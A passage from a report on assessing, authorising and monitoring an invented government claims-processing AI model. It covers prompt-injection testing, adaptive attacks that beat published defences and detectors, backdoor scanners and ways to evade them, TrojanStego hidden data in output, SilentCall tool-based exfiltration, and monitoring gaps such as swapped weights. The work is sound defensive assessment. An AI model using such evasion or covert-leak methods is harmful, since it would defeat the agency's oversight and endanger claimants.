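This protection works only if the agency enforces the limit outside the model rather than relying on the system instructions. Kressel and colleagues recommend that downstream systems, here the case-record system, check authorisation themselves. The program that sends claims to the model could obtain a temporary credential for each claim, valid only for that claim's records. The program would attach the credential to the model's requests without showing it to the model, so a hidden instruction couldn't make the model reveal it.

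Kressel and colleagues also recommend human approval for every action an AI component takes. Like a permission, approval works outside the model, but it depends on the caseworker paying attention.

Even with narrow permissions, a compromised model can do harm with the access it needs for its job. The claims assistant could put a false statement in the current claim's summary or recommend the wrong team, and a backdoor that misroutes certain claims needs only that access. Narrow permissions also wouldn't fully contain a malicious model file that runs code on the server, because the code could collect the temporary credentials as claims arrived and misuse each one in turn. The agency needs other controls for that threat, such as a file format that can't contain code.

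### Identity and authorisation for AI agents

The claims assistant does the same job every time, so its owner can list the permissions it needs. That list is harder to write for an agent that chooses its own steps. In early 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a draft concept paper on this problem and proposed a project to demonstrate solutions.

Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the NIST paper would treat each agent as an identifiable entity instead of anonymous automation running under shared credentials. If several agents share an account, investigators can't tell from the account name which one changed a record, and security staff can't cut off one agent without stopping them all. The NIST paper asks whether an agent should keep one identity permanently or receive a new one for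 each task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its credentials.

It also asks whether an agent's permissions should adapt in real time, since its needs may change as it works. This would be convenient but could weaken the protection that permissions provide. If an agent can get more access by explaining its need, an attacker who controls the agent can supply the explanation. Any decision to widen access should therefore depend on something the agent can't influence, such as the task a staff member originally assigned.

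The project would draw on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program act for a user without that user's password. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, the project would exclude standalone language models and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents it looks up. The claims assistant also retrieves documents, but it is probably in scope because it can change case records.

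In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for evidence on the security of agents. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that one of the center's questions was whether organisations can monitor or constrain the environment where an agent runs. The claims assistant's per-claim credential is one such constraint, and the agency can build it with the access controls it already has.

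## Testing the model and judging what the results prove

An assessor can verify some statements in a security plan in an afternoon. An example from the claims assistant, the invented benefits system, is the statement that the case-record system refuses requests for other claimants' records. The access rule is ordinary code, so it gives the same result each time. Statements about the model's behaviour are harder to test, because the assessor can try only a tiny share of the letters that claimants might send.

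Starting with the records makes sense because every later result depends on knowing which model the assessor tested. The search for backdoors can come last because it is the slowest and least certain part.

The assessor may find that nobody has budgeted for attacking the model. Kressel and colleagues apply penetration testing (CA-8) and vulnerability scanning (RA-5) to a system's environment and platform but not to its model or data, and CA-8 is only in the high baseline. The owner of a moderate system could therefore follow both the baseline and the guide without hiring anyone to attack the model. The owner of the claims assistant should add CA-8 to the plan and include the model in its scope.

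### Records and interviews

The assessor hashes the files on the live server, compares the results with the inventory and verifies the base model's signature. If everything matches, the model under test is the one in service. A match can't reveal tampering that happened before the agency computed its hashes.

Sampling the case notes can reveal tampering that happened before fine-tuning. If someone altered 250 of the 40,000 notes, a random sample of 500 would include at least one altered note about 96% of the time. If the attacker altered only 50, the chance would be about 47%. The person checking the sample would also have to recognise the altered note, which might look normal apart from naming the wrong team. Comparing the sampled notes with an old backup would be more reliable than reading them.

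For interviews with system owners, Kressel and colleagues supply a long set of questions with suggested answers, sorted by control and by element of the system. Three of them, in paraphrase, are:

- **SI-7, integrity:** Which tools check that nobody has altered the model, and what does the organisation do if they detect a change?
- **SI-4, monitoring:** How would the organisation discover that poisoned data had affected the model?
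- **SI-3, malicious code:** How does the organisation watch for backdoors that enter when it trains an existing model further?

The suggested answer on poisoned data sets out a specific procedure: staff build a set of test cases with answers that people have checked, compare the model's results with those answers, investigate the source of any differences and alert the security office. Kressel and colleagues warn elsewhere that reference data may be incomplete or unlike the data a system handles in use. For example, a test set made from last year's claims would not cover a benefit introduced this year.

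The suggested answer on backdoors is much weaker because it is a single sentence with a blank for the methods, which an owner could fill with a product name. The assessor should therefore ask to see the latest result and find out who reviewed it and what they did next. A good interview shows that staff have a procedure and understand it, but the assessor still has to test whether the procedure works.

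### Unsafe code in model files

The assessor should scan the exact files in use for unsafe code, including any adapters and converted copies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, points out that someone could insert unsafe code or substitute different weights whenever a model is converted or repackaged.

A clean scan shows only that the scanner recognised nothing dangerous. The same review cites a report by the security company ReversingLabs on malicious model packages that evaded a platform's scanning. The assessor can reach a firmer conclusion by confirming that all the weights are in a format that can't hold commands, such as safetensors, and then reviewing the code that loads them, but none of these checks would detect altered weights.

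### Testing for prompt injection

To test the threat statement for prompt injection, the assessor uploads letters through the ordinary claim form. Each letter contains hostile instructions and a disqualifying fact, and the attack succeeds if the fact is missing from the summary.

The assessor has to define success before starting, because the definition affects the count. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a NIST evaluation that counted every harmful action a model attempted, even if its tools blocked the action. By that measure, the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send out login credentials in 37% of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations. For the claims assistant, the assessor should count attempts and completed harm separately, since attempts measure the model and completed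 harm measures the whole system. The gap between the models also shows why the agency can't rely on test results for a different model.

Suppose the assessor sends 300 independent letters and none succeeds. The true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, and setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

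Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer. The limit means that if the rate were above 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is probably 1%.

If each hostile document had a 1% chance of success, the 10 that the agency expects each year would have about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of producing at least one success. The risk assessment assumed 5% per document, which gave a 40% chance. A test run with no successes would be strong evidence against that assumption for letters like the ones tested, because at 5% it would happen about once in five million tries. In NIST's tables, the overall likelihood for the year would fall from High to Moderate, but with a moderate impact, the risk would still be Moderate.

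More testing lowers the upper limit slowly. The assessor would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring the annual figure down to 1%. If one of the original 300 letters had succeeded, the upper limit would be about 1.6% per letter, and the agency would have a known weakness to fix.

The calculation also fails if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the assessor wrote 30 letters and made ten small variations of each. If all ten variations of a letter succeed or fail together, the assessor has effectively run only 30 tests. The upper limit is then 9.5% per letter, so the chance of at least one success in a year could be as high as 63%.

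### Attackers who adapt

The 1% limit holds only if real hostile letters come from the same population as the test letters. But an attacker can keep revising a letter until it works. Suppose one in 10,000 possible wordings gets past the defences. The assessor's 300 letters would have about a 3% chance of including such a wording. An attacker who learns from each failure could find one much faster than by random guessing, and then reuse it.

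*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its developer's rules). The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence, mainly with software that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

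Two of the defences tried to keep the model focused on its task by marking trusted text or repeating the user's request. Attacks from a standard set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks also got past detectors, which are separate programs that try to recognise hostile text. They beat three of the four detectors tested more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

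Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls both times. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

These figures are not forecasts for the claims assistant. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and gave their attack software the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A claimant sees neither a score nor the summary, but could practise on the public base model. A caseworker helping a dishonest claimant could also read the real summaries. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank them. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

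Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test can prove a defence is robust. Testers can only try hard to break it and fail. The assessor should therefore run two exercises. In the first, staff can repeat a fixed set of letters after every change to see whether the assistant has become easier to fool. In the second, testers who know the defences keep revising their letters for an agreed number of days. These revised attempts aren't independent, so the assessor shouldn't calculate an upper limit from them. The assessment report should instead state how long the testers worked, what they knew and what they could see.

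People should read the summaries that decide the result. Nasr and colleagues found that AI models used to grade outputs can be fooled too.

### Leaks of personal data

The test of the access rule covers leaks from other claimants' records. The assessor also has to test whether the model reveals details from the case notes that are stored in its weights.

To test for retained details, the assessor can give the model the opening of a real case note and check whether it supplies facts from the rest. The assessor should also try notes that the agency left out of the fine-tuning data, because a model can sometimes produce a common detail correctly without having been trained on the note. If the model reveals nothing from 300 randomly chosen notes, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1%, or 400 of the 40,000 notes. A better extraction method might recover more.

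Reading the model's output might not reveal a deliberate leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which researchers trained models to hide 32 bits of secret data, about four characters, in ordinary-looking text. A receiver who knew the code recovered the secret with 87% accuracy, and people struggled to tell the text from normal output. An attacker would have to train the model to do this and then obtain its output, so accidental memorisation is a more likely problem for the claims assistant.

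### Searching for backdoors

The assessor has to search for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In 2024 Anthropic researchers reported in *Sleeper Agents* that several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove backdoors they had planted in language models. Researchers have since developed ways to find some backdoors, mostly simple ones planted in a laboratory.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations under different settings. A poisoned model will often reproduce those examples, including the trigger.

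The scanner then picks out phrases that recur in this text and tests each as a possible trigger by checking for three signs: the model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs sharply from what the model writes without the phrase. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

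Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is still about 21%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

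Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that the claims assistant's base model contains a backdoor. If the scanner would detect 36 out of 41 such backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.25%. But if half of the backdoors an attacker might use are of a type the scanner can't detect, a clean result lowers it only to about 1.1%. Nobody knows the real proportion, because the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers made themselves.

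Testing would probably miss some backdoors. In two backdoored models, the detection method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found text related to the trigger, but none that activated the backdoor. It found phrases about deployment in a model triggered by a fixed deployment marker, and requests to play an old-fashioned character in one triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. These could still help an investigator. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked only on toy examples and failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor did.

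The assessor should compare the log of tool requests as well as the model's summaries. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that secretly sends data out through a tool when its trigger appears, while giving the user the same reply as usual. If the claims assistant had a similar backdoor, it could make improper changes to case records while its summaries looked correct.

Another approach examines the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. When the attacker trained the model to evade this method, it no longer ranked the trigger first. Backdoor scanners therefore have the same weakness as defences against prompt injection, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a published scanner will catch an attacker who has read about it.

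The agency should scan both the base model and the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning could introduce a backdoor, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself triggered one. The scanner's output may contain real case notes that the model memorised, so the output needs the same protection as the notes.

Unlike most users of scanners, the agency has the 40,000 notes used to fine-tune its model, so staff can search them for phrases that appear unusually often with one team. This could expose the misrouting backdoor described in the threat model even if the scanner missed it, though an attacker who varied the wording might still avoid notice.

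### Who can do the work and what access they need

Kressel and colleagues recommend that organisations identify AI specialists to help manage security risks. The team assessing the claims assistant needs someone who knows the federal controls and someone experienced in attacking language models. It also needs a caseworker, because a technical tester may not realise that a missing date changes who qualifies for a benefit.

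Automated tools can't yet replace human testers. In a selected set of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human participants in all of them. The human figure is the combined result of a large competition, so one hired tester probably wouldn't match it. Nasr and colleagues advise organisations to give human testers full details of the defences. They also encourage designers to attack their own defences, since designers are often best placed to know the weak points. In an assessment, designers can suggest attacks, while the assessor remains responsible for judging the results.

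The tests an assessor can run also depend on access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the weights, attackers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs, and attackers who see only the final text. Assessors differ in the same way. The agency has the claims model's weights, so its assessor can run every test described here on that model. For the vendor's translation model, the assessor sees only the translations.

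The assessor can still send documents with known correct translations to the vendor and check whether hidden instructions in them change the output. The agency should get the vendor's permission first, because hostile test documents may look like a real attack. Microsoft's scanner won't work through the vendor's interface, so only the vendor can scan its model. If the vendor supplies results, the assessment report should identify them as the vendor's evidence. It should also give the date and model version, because a result for an earlier version is weak evidence about the current one.

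### Reporting results that leave doubt

An assessor can justify writing "not present" only when a check covers every possible case. For example, the assessor can write that the weights files contain no executable code if the format of every file rules it out. If a search covers only some cases, the assessor should write "not found" and give the method, the amount of testing and the kinds of attack the search could have missed. If the assessor had no access, they should write "not tested".

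Copying a scanner's label into the report without explanation can mislead the reader. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an early trial of a scanner on three backdoored models and five clean ones. The scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" because it had found anomalies but no clear harmful action. An authorising official who sees only that label might reject a safe model, so the assessor should explain what the scanner found and how often it raises false alarms.

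The assessor should also report on the control and the model separately. If the agency ran its backdoor scan exactly as the security plan requires, the control works as described, but no available test can establish whether the model contains a backdoor. Kressel and colleagues accept that poisoning may go undetected even with vigilant monitoring and testing. The assessor should state this in the report and describe what would limit the harm if the model did have a backdoor, such as the account's narrow permissions and the caseworkers' checks on routing. The authorising official needs both facts to decide whether to accept the risk.

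The table gives suitable wording for five invented results from the claims assistant's assessment.

| Question | Result | Wording for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Are the approved model files in service? | Every hash matched | "On the test date, all model files in service matched the approved record." |
| Do the weights files contain executable code? | All are in safetensors format | "Not present. The file format cannot hold executable code." |
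| Can a letter make the model omit a disqualifying fact? | No success in 300 independent letters, or in ten days of work by two testers who knew the defences | "Not found. For letters like the 300 tested, the 95% upper limit is about 1% per letter. This limit does not apply to an attacker who adapts." |
| Does the claims model contain a backdoor? | The scan found no trigger | "Not found. The scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response and may miss others. Whether the model has a backdoor remains unknown." |
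| Does the translation model contain a backdoor? | The vendor did not provide the files or any scan results | "Not tested. The agency has no evidence either way." |

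## Authorising the system, tracking weaknesses and approving model changes

The assessment of the claims assistant, the invented benefits system, could not establish whether either of its models contains a backdoor. The authorising official must still decide whether to authorise the system, because waiting is unlikely to provide an answer.

### What the official needs to see

An official who isn't an AI specialist could read the whole authorisation package and still not know what a compromised model could do. The executive summary should therefore answer four questions:

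- What could an attacker who controlled the assistant's output do with its current permissions?
- Which results say "not found" or "not tested", and what would limit the harm if the model turned out to be compromised?
- How accurate is the model, both overall and for each team it sends claims to?
- Could caseworkers process claims without the assistant, and for how long?

The last question matters because an official can't rely on switching the assistant off in an emergency if the agency has no way to work without it.

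The official can authorise the system, authorise it with conditions or refuse. Under DoD policy, if steps were skipped or the evidence is inadequate, the system can receive only a limited authorisation with conditions, and its owner must record the gaps in the plan of action and milestones. If scans find a high or critical flaw that staff can't fix before deployment, the official must refuse or justify the decision in that plan.

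The rule on inadequate evidence is hard to apply to models because agencies that download open-weight models often can't see all the training data. If that alone made the evidence inadequate, their systems would stay on conditional authorisations indefinitely, and the conditions would become a formality. It is better to set only conditions that somebody can meet. The translation vendor could disclose its model version, so a deadline for that makes sense. A deadline would not get the agency the base model's training data, so the official should accept that gap in writing.

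The official could reasonably authorise the claims assistant for 12 months on three conditions. The case-record system must keep limiting the assistant to the current claimant's records, the vendor must agree within 90 days to identify its model version, and nobody may add a tool without the official's approval. The official would be right to refuse if the assistant's account could change any record and the owner couldn't restrict that access.

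### Whether poor performance is a security matter

DoD has good reason not to make authorising officials responsible for a model's performance, even though performance figures inform their decisions. For example, an agency's benefits managers know better than a security official how many misrouted claims the agency can tolerate.

But poisoning can look like poor performance, and DoD's guide lists drift and degraded performance alongside data poisoning as threats to a model in service. The guide also calls for security monitoring to detect departures from trained behaviour, but leaves accuracy thresholds to the department's AI office and system owners.

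Suppose the claims assistant routes 96% of claims correctly (an invented figure) and so makes 20,000 errors a year. A backdoor that misrouted another 500 claims would lower its accuracy to 95.9%, which nobody would notice. If all 500 went to one team, that team's error rate might reveal the problem. A fall to 90% would be obvious, but the cause might be a redesigned claim form rather than a backdoor.

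Managers can therefore remain responsible for deciding whether 96% is good enough, but they shouldn't be the only people who investigate a fall. The official could require staff to tell the security team about any unexplained drop below an agreed level and any group of errors that share a phrase, a team or a document source. The security team would treat each report as a possible compromise until somebody found the cause.

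### Recording a weakness that has no patch

DoD says owners must track unmitigated risks and close them through the plan of action. That works for an outdated library, but an entry for prompt injection may never close. An owner might keep postponing the completion date, or close the entry after installing a filter that attackers can get past, and either would mislead the authorising official.

FedRAMP has abolished these plans for cloud providers. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that providers mostly used them to accept weaknesses for long periods, so providers will now publish a list of accepted weaknesses instead. Agencies still keep their own plans, and FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) advises using providers' reports to update them where relevant, for example when an agency keeps using a service whose accepted weaknesses put the agency's systems at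 risk.

Two of the programme's new terms are useful for models. FedRAMP (2026) defines a "partially mitigated" vulnerability as one that an attacker could still exploit, although exploitation is now less likely or less harmful. An "accepted" vulnerability is one that the provider doesn't intend to eliminate or reduce to a negligible risk, or hasn't done so within the maximum time allowed. Prompt injection in the claims assistant fits both definitions, so its entry should set deadlines for the protective measures and the next review, but not for eliminating the weakness.

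All the details in this example are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | The claims model may follow instructions hidden in a claimant's documents. No known fix removes this weakness. |
| Evidence | No attack succeeded in 300 independent letters, or in ten days of work by two testers who knew the defences. An attacker might still succeed. |
| Risk | Moderate without the measures below. Low with them, because a successful letter could affect only the sender's own claim. |
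| Owner | Head of claims processing |
| Measures in place | A temporary credential limits the assistant to the current claimant's records. Software compares each document's stored text with its visible text. Ordinary code rejects summaries containing web addresses or other claimants' reference numbers. |
| Measure due | From 1 March 2027, caseworkers read the original documents for every payment above $10,000 and for a random 5% of other claims. |
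| Status | Partially mitigated. The authorising official accepts the remaining risk until the review date. |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if staff change the model, its instructions or its tools |
| Trigger for withdrawal | Staff switch the assistant off if a document makes it reveal or change another claimant's record, or if they find two successful attacks within three months. The official then decides whether to withdraw the authorisation. |

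One attack on another claimant's record is enough because ordinary code should block every such request. The figure of two attacks comes from the risk assessment's estimate of 0.5 successes a year. At that rate, there is a less than 1% chance of two or more successes in three months, so if that happened, the estimate would probably be wrong.

The trigger counts only the attacks that staff discover. Two successful attacks found in a 5% sample would suggest about 40 among all the claims from which the sample was drawn, though an estimate based on two cases is very rough.

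### What CVE numbers and severity scores cover

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a publicly known flaw, usually in a particular product. DoD expects teams to scan for these flaws before a model enters service, but tells officials that vulnerabilities are only one part of the risk decision.

CVE numbers can cover flaws in the claims assistant's operating system, the program that loads the weights and the libraries it uses. They can also cover a flaw in a product built around a model, as with EchoLeak.

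Other model weaknesses fit the system badly. Language models' general tendency to follow planted instructions has no single affected version and no fixed version to install. Poisoned case notes affect only the agency's own model, so a public number would not help anyone else. A backdoor in a popular base model would be a better candidate for a number, because other users could check whether they had the same file, but only after someone had found the backdoor. The harm in a particular system also depends on the model's permissions, so a severity score is a poor guide to it.

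In 2026 the US government changed how agencies and cloud providers rank flaws. On 10 June, CISA issued BOD 26-04, a directive that ranks flaws by public exposure, known exploitation, how easily attackers can automate an attack, and technical impact (FedRAMP, 2026). Agencies must follow its deadlines from 7 December 2026. Lunato and Hughes, writing for the vendor Knox Systems, say that for cloud providers the new approach replaces severity-score rankings and fixed deadlines of 30, 90 and 180 days.

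The directive is about prioritising security updates, so it offers little help with a weakness that no update can fix. FedRAMP's own rules, which become mandatory for providers on the same date, are broader. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) notes that earlier guidance generally covered only CVE-type flaws, and requires providers to manage other weaknesses too. Its definition of a vulnerability includes weak processes and procedures, so it seems to cover a vendor's practice of letting staff edit training data without review. A weakness also counts as reachable from the internet if hostile material can reach it indirectly, for example when a model reads an uploaded letter.

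The deadlines depend on the provider's certification class, the potential harm to agencies, how easily an attacker could reach the weakness and whether exploitation is likely. In Class C, the second-highest class, a provider should reduce a weakness with the second-highest impact rating within 4 days if it is reachable from the internet and likely to be exploited. If exploitation is unlikely, the provider has 64 days. A partial mitigation that lowers the impact rating is enough, so a provider could meet the deadline for a prompt injection weakness by narrowing the model's permissions. These rules don't bind an agency running its own model, but the agency could adopt the same approach.

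### Which changes need a new decision

DoD says that adding a model to an approved system typically won't require a new authorisation, provided staff check that it doesn't introduce unacceptable risk. This may seem to conflict with NIST's warning about the effects of minor configuration changes, which appears under the control on impact analyses (CM-4).

These positions are compatible because an impact analysis and a new authorisation are separate steps. Every change to a model needs some analysis, but a replacement model may not need a new authorisation if testing shows that the risk is no higher. Staff could misread DoD's "typically" as permission to skip the analysis.

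Suppose someone shortens the claims assistant's system instructions by deleting a sentence that tells it to treat letters as evidence rather than instructions. The assistant might still pass the behaviour check, because it handles ordinary claims as accurately as before, but be more likely to follow instructions in a letter. Staff would find the problem only if they also reran the fixed set of hostile letters.

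NIST defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. The table applies that test to the claims assistant. The agency should agree these rules with the official before the system enters service, as DoD advises for the conditions that lead to retraining.

| Change | What staff check | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New weights from a developer | Signature and hashes, followed by a full assessment of the model, including attacks by testers who know the defences | The authorising official decides whether the system needs a new authorisation |
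| New fine-tuning of the same base model | Sources and editors of the new case notes; backdoor scan; behaviour check; hostile letters; tests for leaked personal data | The change board, unless the data comes from a new source or any result is worse, in which case the official decides |
| Edited system instructions | Review by someone who did not write the edit; behaviour check; hostile letters | The reviewer, unless the edit removes a safeguard or gives the assistant a new task, in which case the official decides |
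| New tool | Permissions; updated threat statements; hostile letters written to misuse the tool | The official, because the tool changes what a compromised model could do |
| New retrieval source | Who can write to the source; tests with false text planted in a copy | The change board if only authorised staff can write to it; otherwise the official |
| Unannounced vendor update | Documents with known correct translations; the vendor's explanation of the change | The system owner suspends the service; the official decides whether to resume if the vendor cannot explain the change |

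Staff should compare each new version of the model with the one the official authorised, because small changes can add up. Ten edits that each lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points would lower it by 3 points in total, though each might pass a comparison with the version before it.

### How much notice a cloud provider must give

The agency can enforce these rules on its own staff, but a vendor decides when to change its model. If the translation vendor had a FedRAMP certification, it would have to follow FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), under which providers classify their own changes and generally notify customers instead of seeking approval.

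Routine changes, such as performance tuning and normal fixes, need no formal notice. "Adaptive" changes need notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes them. FedRAMP's examples of adaptive changes include adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services. "Transformative" changes, which could alter earlier judgements about risk, need a first notice at least 30 business days before they start and a second at least 10 business days before they start. A provider that wanted to start training on federal customer data would have to give this advance notice.

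Under these rules, the agency could learn about a new translation model two weeks after its introduction. The claims assistant handles 20,000 claims in that time, some of them translated. FedRAMP's examples don't mention edits to system instructions, and a provider might well classify those as routine and send no notice. Since October 2026, FedRAMP has linked CM-4 to the provider's duty to evaluate changes, but the provider must show its evaluation records only to FedRAMP, on request. An agency that wants advance notice of every model change should require it in the contract.

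The rules have applied to new certifications under 20x, FedRAMP's newer scheme, since 4 July 2026. They become mandatory on 1 January 2027 for existing 20x certifications and for the older scheme, Rev5, with grace periods for both. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) says one aim of the new process is to reduce the burden on agencies.

### The reforms at FedRAMP and the Defense Department

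FedRAMP now issues "certifications" instead of "authorizations", because many people wrongly believed that a FedRAMP authorisation meant the whole government had accepted a service's risk. Classes A to D replace the low, moderate and high levels, and a record of the provider's security decisions replaces the security plan. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full 20x certification in Class C on 2 November 2026, and was still developing the requirements for Class D.

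The replacement that the Defense Department announced for its risk framework (Department of War, 2025) is less settled. Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026) reported in February that the department had not yet released it. The new framework is meant to move towards continuous authorisation, in which approval depends on constant evidence that a system remains secure. The department's AI guide said in 2025 that officials still had to define the criteria for AI systems.

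A Navy technology official told Federal News Network that she wanted to measure how quickly staff can act against an intruder, remove the intruder and return to normal. These measures would need some adjustment for models, because an intruder who poisoned the case notes could be gone before anyone fine-tuned the model on them. The network would then look normal while the model kept misrouting claims.

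### Whether faster authorisation helps or harms scrutiny

Kroger (2026), in *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage*, argues that slow approval keeps software with known flaws in use. If a system has 100 vulnerabilities and a new version has 90, blocking the new version until it is perfect makes everyone less safe. Kroger works for Rise8, a defence software contractor, so he has an interest in faster approval, but the argument is sound for conventional software. He also wants thorough monitoring and technical assessors who check evidence as teams produce it.

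Sceptics worry about what will count as evidence. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* reports their fear that companies will race to meet automation and reporting requirements without becoming more secure. Coalfire assesses cloud providers, so it too has a stake in the rules. FedRAMP has partly addressed this concern by barring providers from using generative AI output as a factual record of a system's state.

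A related dispute concerns the certification of defence contractors. In July 2026, the Defense Department paused the next phase of its certification programme, which would have required more assessments by outside firms. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who called compliance "a point in time check" and said assessors were concerned about how they would show that contractors were following federal policy. Both points apply to models. A yearly assessment soon becomes outdated if the agency fine-tunes its model every month, but continuous reports cannot replace it if they cover only servers and software packages.

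Kroger's comparison of 100 flaws with 90 also works only if someone can count the flaws. Nobody can count the prompts that would fool a new model, and nobody can rule out a backdoor in it, so a newer version isn't necessarily safer. Testing also takes time. An agency that approved new weights in two days would have to skip most of the ten days of attacks in the claims assistant's assessment.

The time allowed for approval should therefore depend on the change. The agency could approve a server patch, or a return to a previously assessed model version, within hours. It should allow at least two weeks for new weights, unless the model in service is doing enough harm to justify switching it off in the meantime.

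## Monitoring a model after authorisation

Two guides that helped shape the claims assistant's security plan seem to disagree about monitoring. Kressel and colleagues call the framework's monitoring step "largely unaffected" and leave it to existing NIST documents, while DoD says being able to monitor an AI system's performance and security is "of utmost importance".

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. By "largely unaffected by this guidance", Kressel and colleagues mean that their own guide adds little to the monitoring step, not that AI leaves monitoring unchanged. Their interview questions include how an owner would discover poisoned data. DoD's guide explains why monitoring matters better than it explains how to do it. It calls for new vulnerability and code scans whenever staff add a model, and a review of security controls at least once a year, but sets no frequency for performance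 checks. An authorising official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, but has to justify this in the plan of action and milestones and in a formal exception to policy.

An owner who followed both guides would still have to decide what to measure, how often, and which results should raise an alarm.

### What FedRAMP requires and whether it is current

FedRAMP has a detailed monitoring schedule, but it binds cloud providers. In our invented example of a benefits system, the claims assistant, it could therefore cover the agency's cloud host and the translation vendor but not the agency itself.

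In November 2025, FedRAMP (2025) combined ten older documents into a *Continuous Monitoring Playbook*. Every month, a provider scans its operating systems, web applications and databases, then uploads an updated inventory and plan of action. Every year, an independent assessor tests a core set of controls and any affected by changes, and must cover every control within three years. The provider also rehearses its incident response plan each year. If its security team identifies a suspected loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the provider has one hour to tell affected customers and FedRAMP. FedRAMP says it lacks the capacity to watch every service under the older scheme, so each agency must review the results for the services it uses.

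The playbook is already being replaced. FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules on 24 June 2026 and moved the older documents to a legacy site. *Significant Changes*, the web version of one of the playbook's chapters, is now marked as for reference only. After CISA's directive on security updates, FedRAMP moved the deadline for complying with its new vulnerability rules from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. It called the monthly scanning process "insufficient". Providers that miss the date can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

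Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes the new monitoring requirements as substantially broader. Under FedRAMP's vulnerability rules, providers must keep verifying that their resources and processes operate as intended. A Class C provider should check anything likely to drift at least every 14 days, and a Class D provider at least every 7 days.

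Customers will hear from providers less often, though. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires a report every three months, where the playbook required monthly uploads. FedRAMP gives providers a grace period until their first independent assessment that starts after 1 January 2027. The claims assistant handles 125,000 claims in three months, so the agency can't rely on these reports to discover problems.

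### What the schedule would miss

Suppose a cloud provider ran the claims assistant and followed the playbook exactly, but the model contained the misrouting backdoor from the threat model. The monthly scan would not find the backdoor. The inventory would be correct, since the model in service is the approved one. The plan of action would have no entry for it, because entries for scanned weaknesses use the scanner's reference number, and no scanner has one for this backdoor.

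Replaced weights could also escape notice. The playbook lets a provider treat 1,000 servers built from the same image as one inventory item and, with approval, scan only a sample of them. If an intruder swapped the weights on one server, that server would probably not be in the sample, and the scanner might not read the weights even if it were. The provider has to show that the servers in each group are identical, but that check would reveal the swap only if it included the model files.

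The one-hour rule covers all these cases in principle, since each involves a loss of integrity. But the hour starts only when the provider's staff identify the problem.

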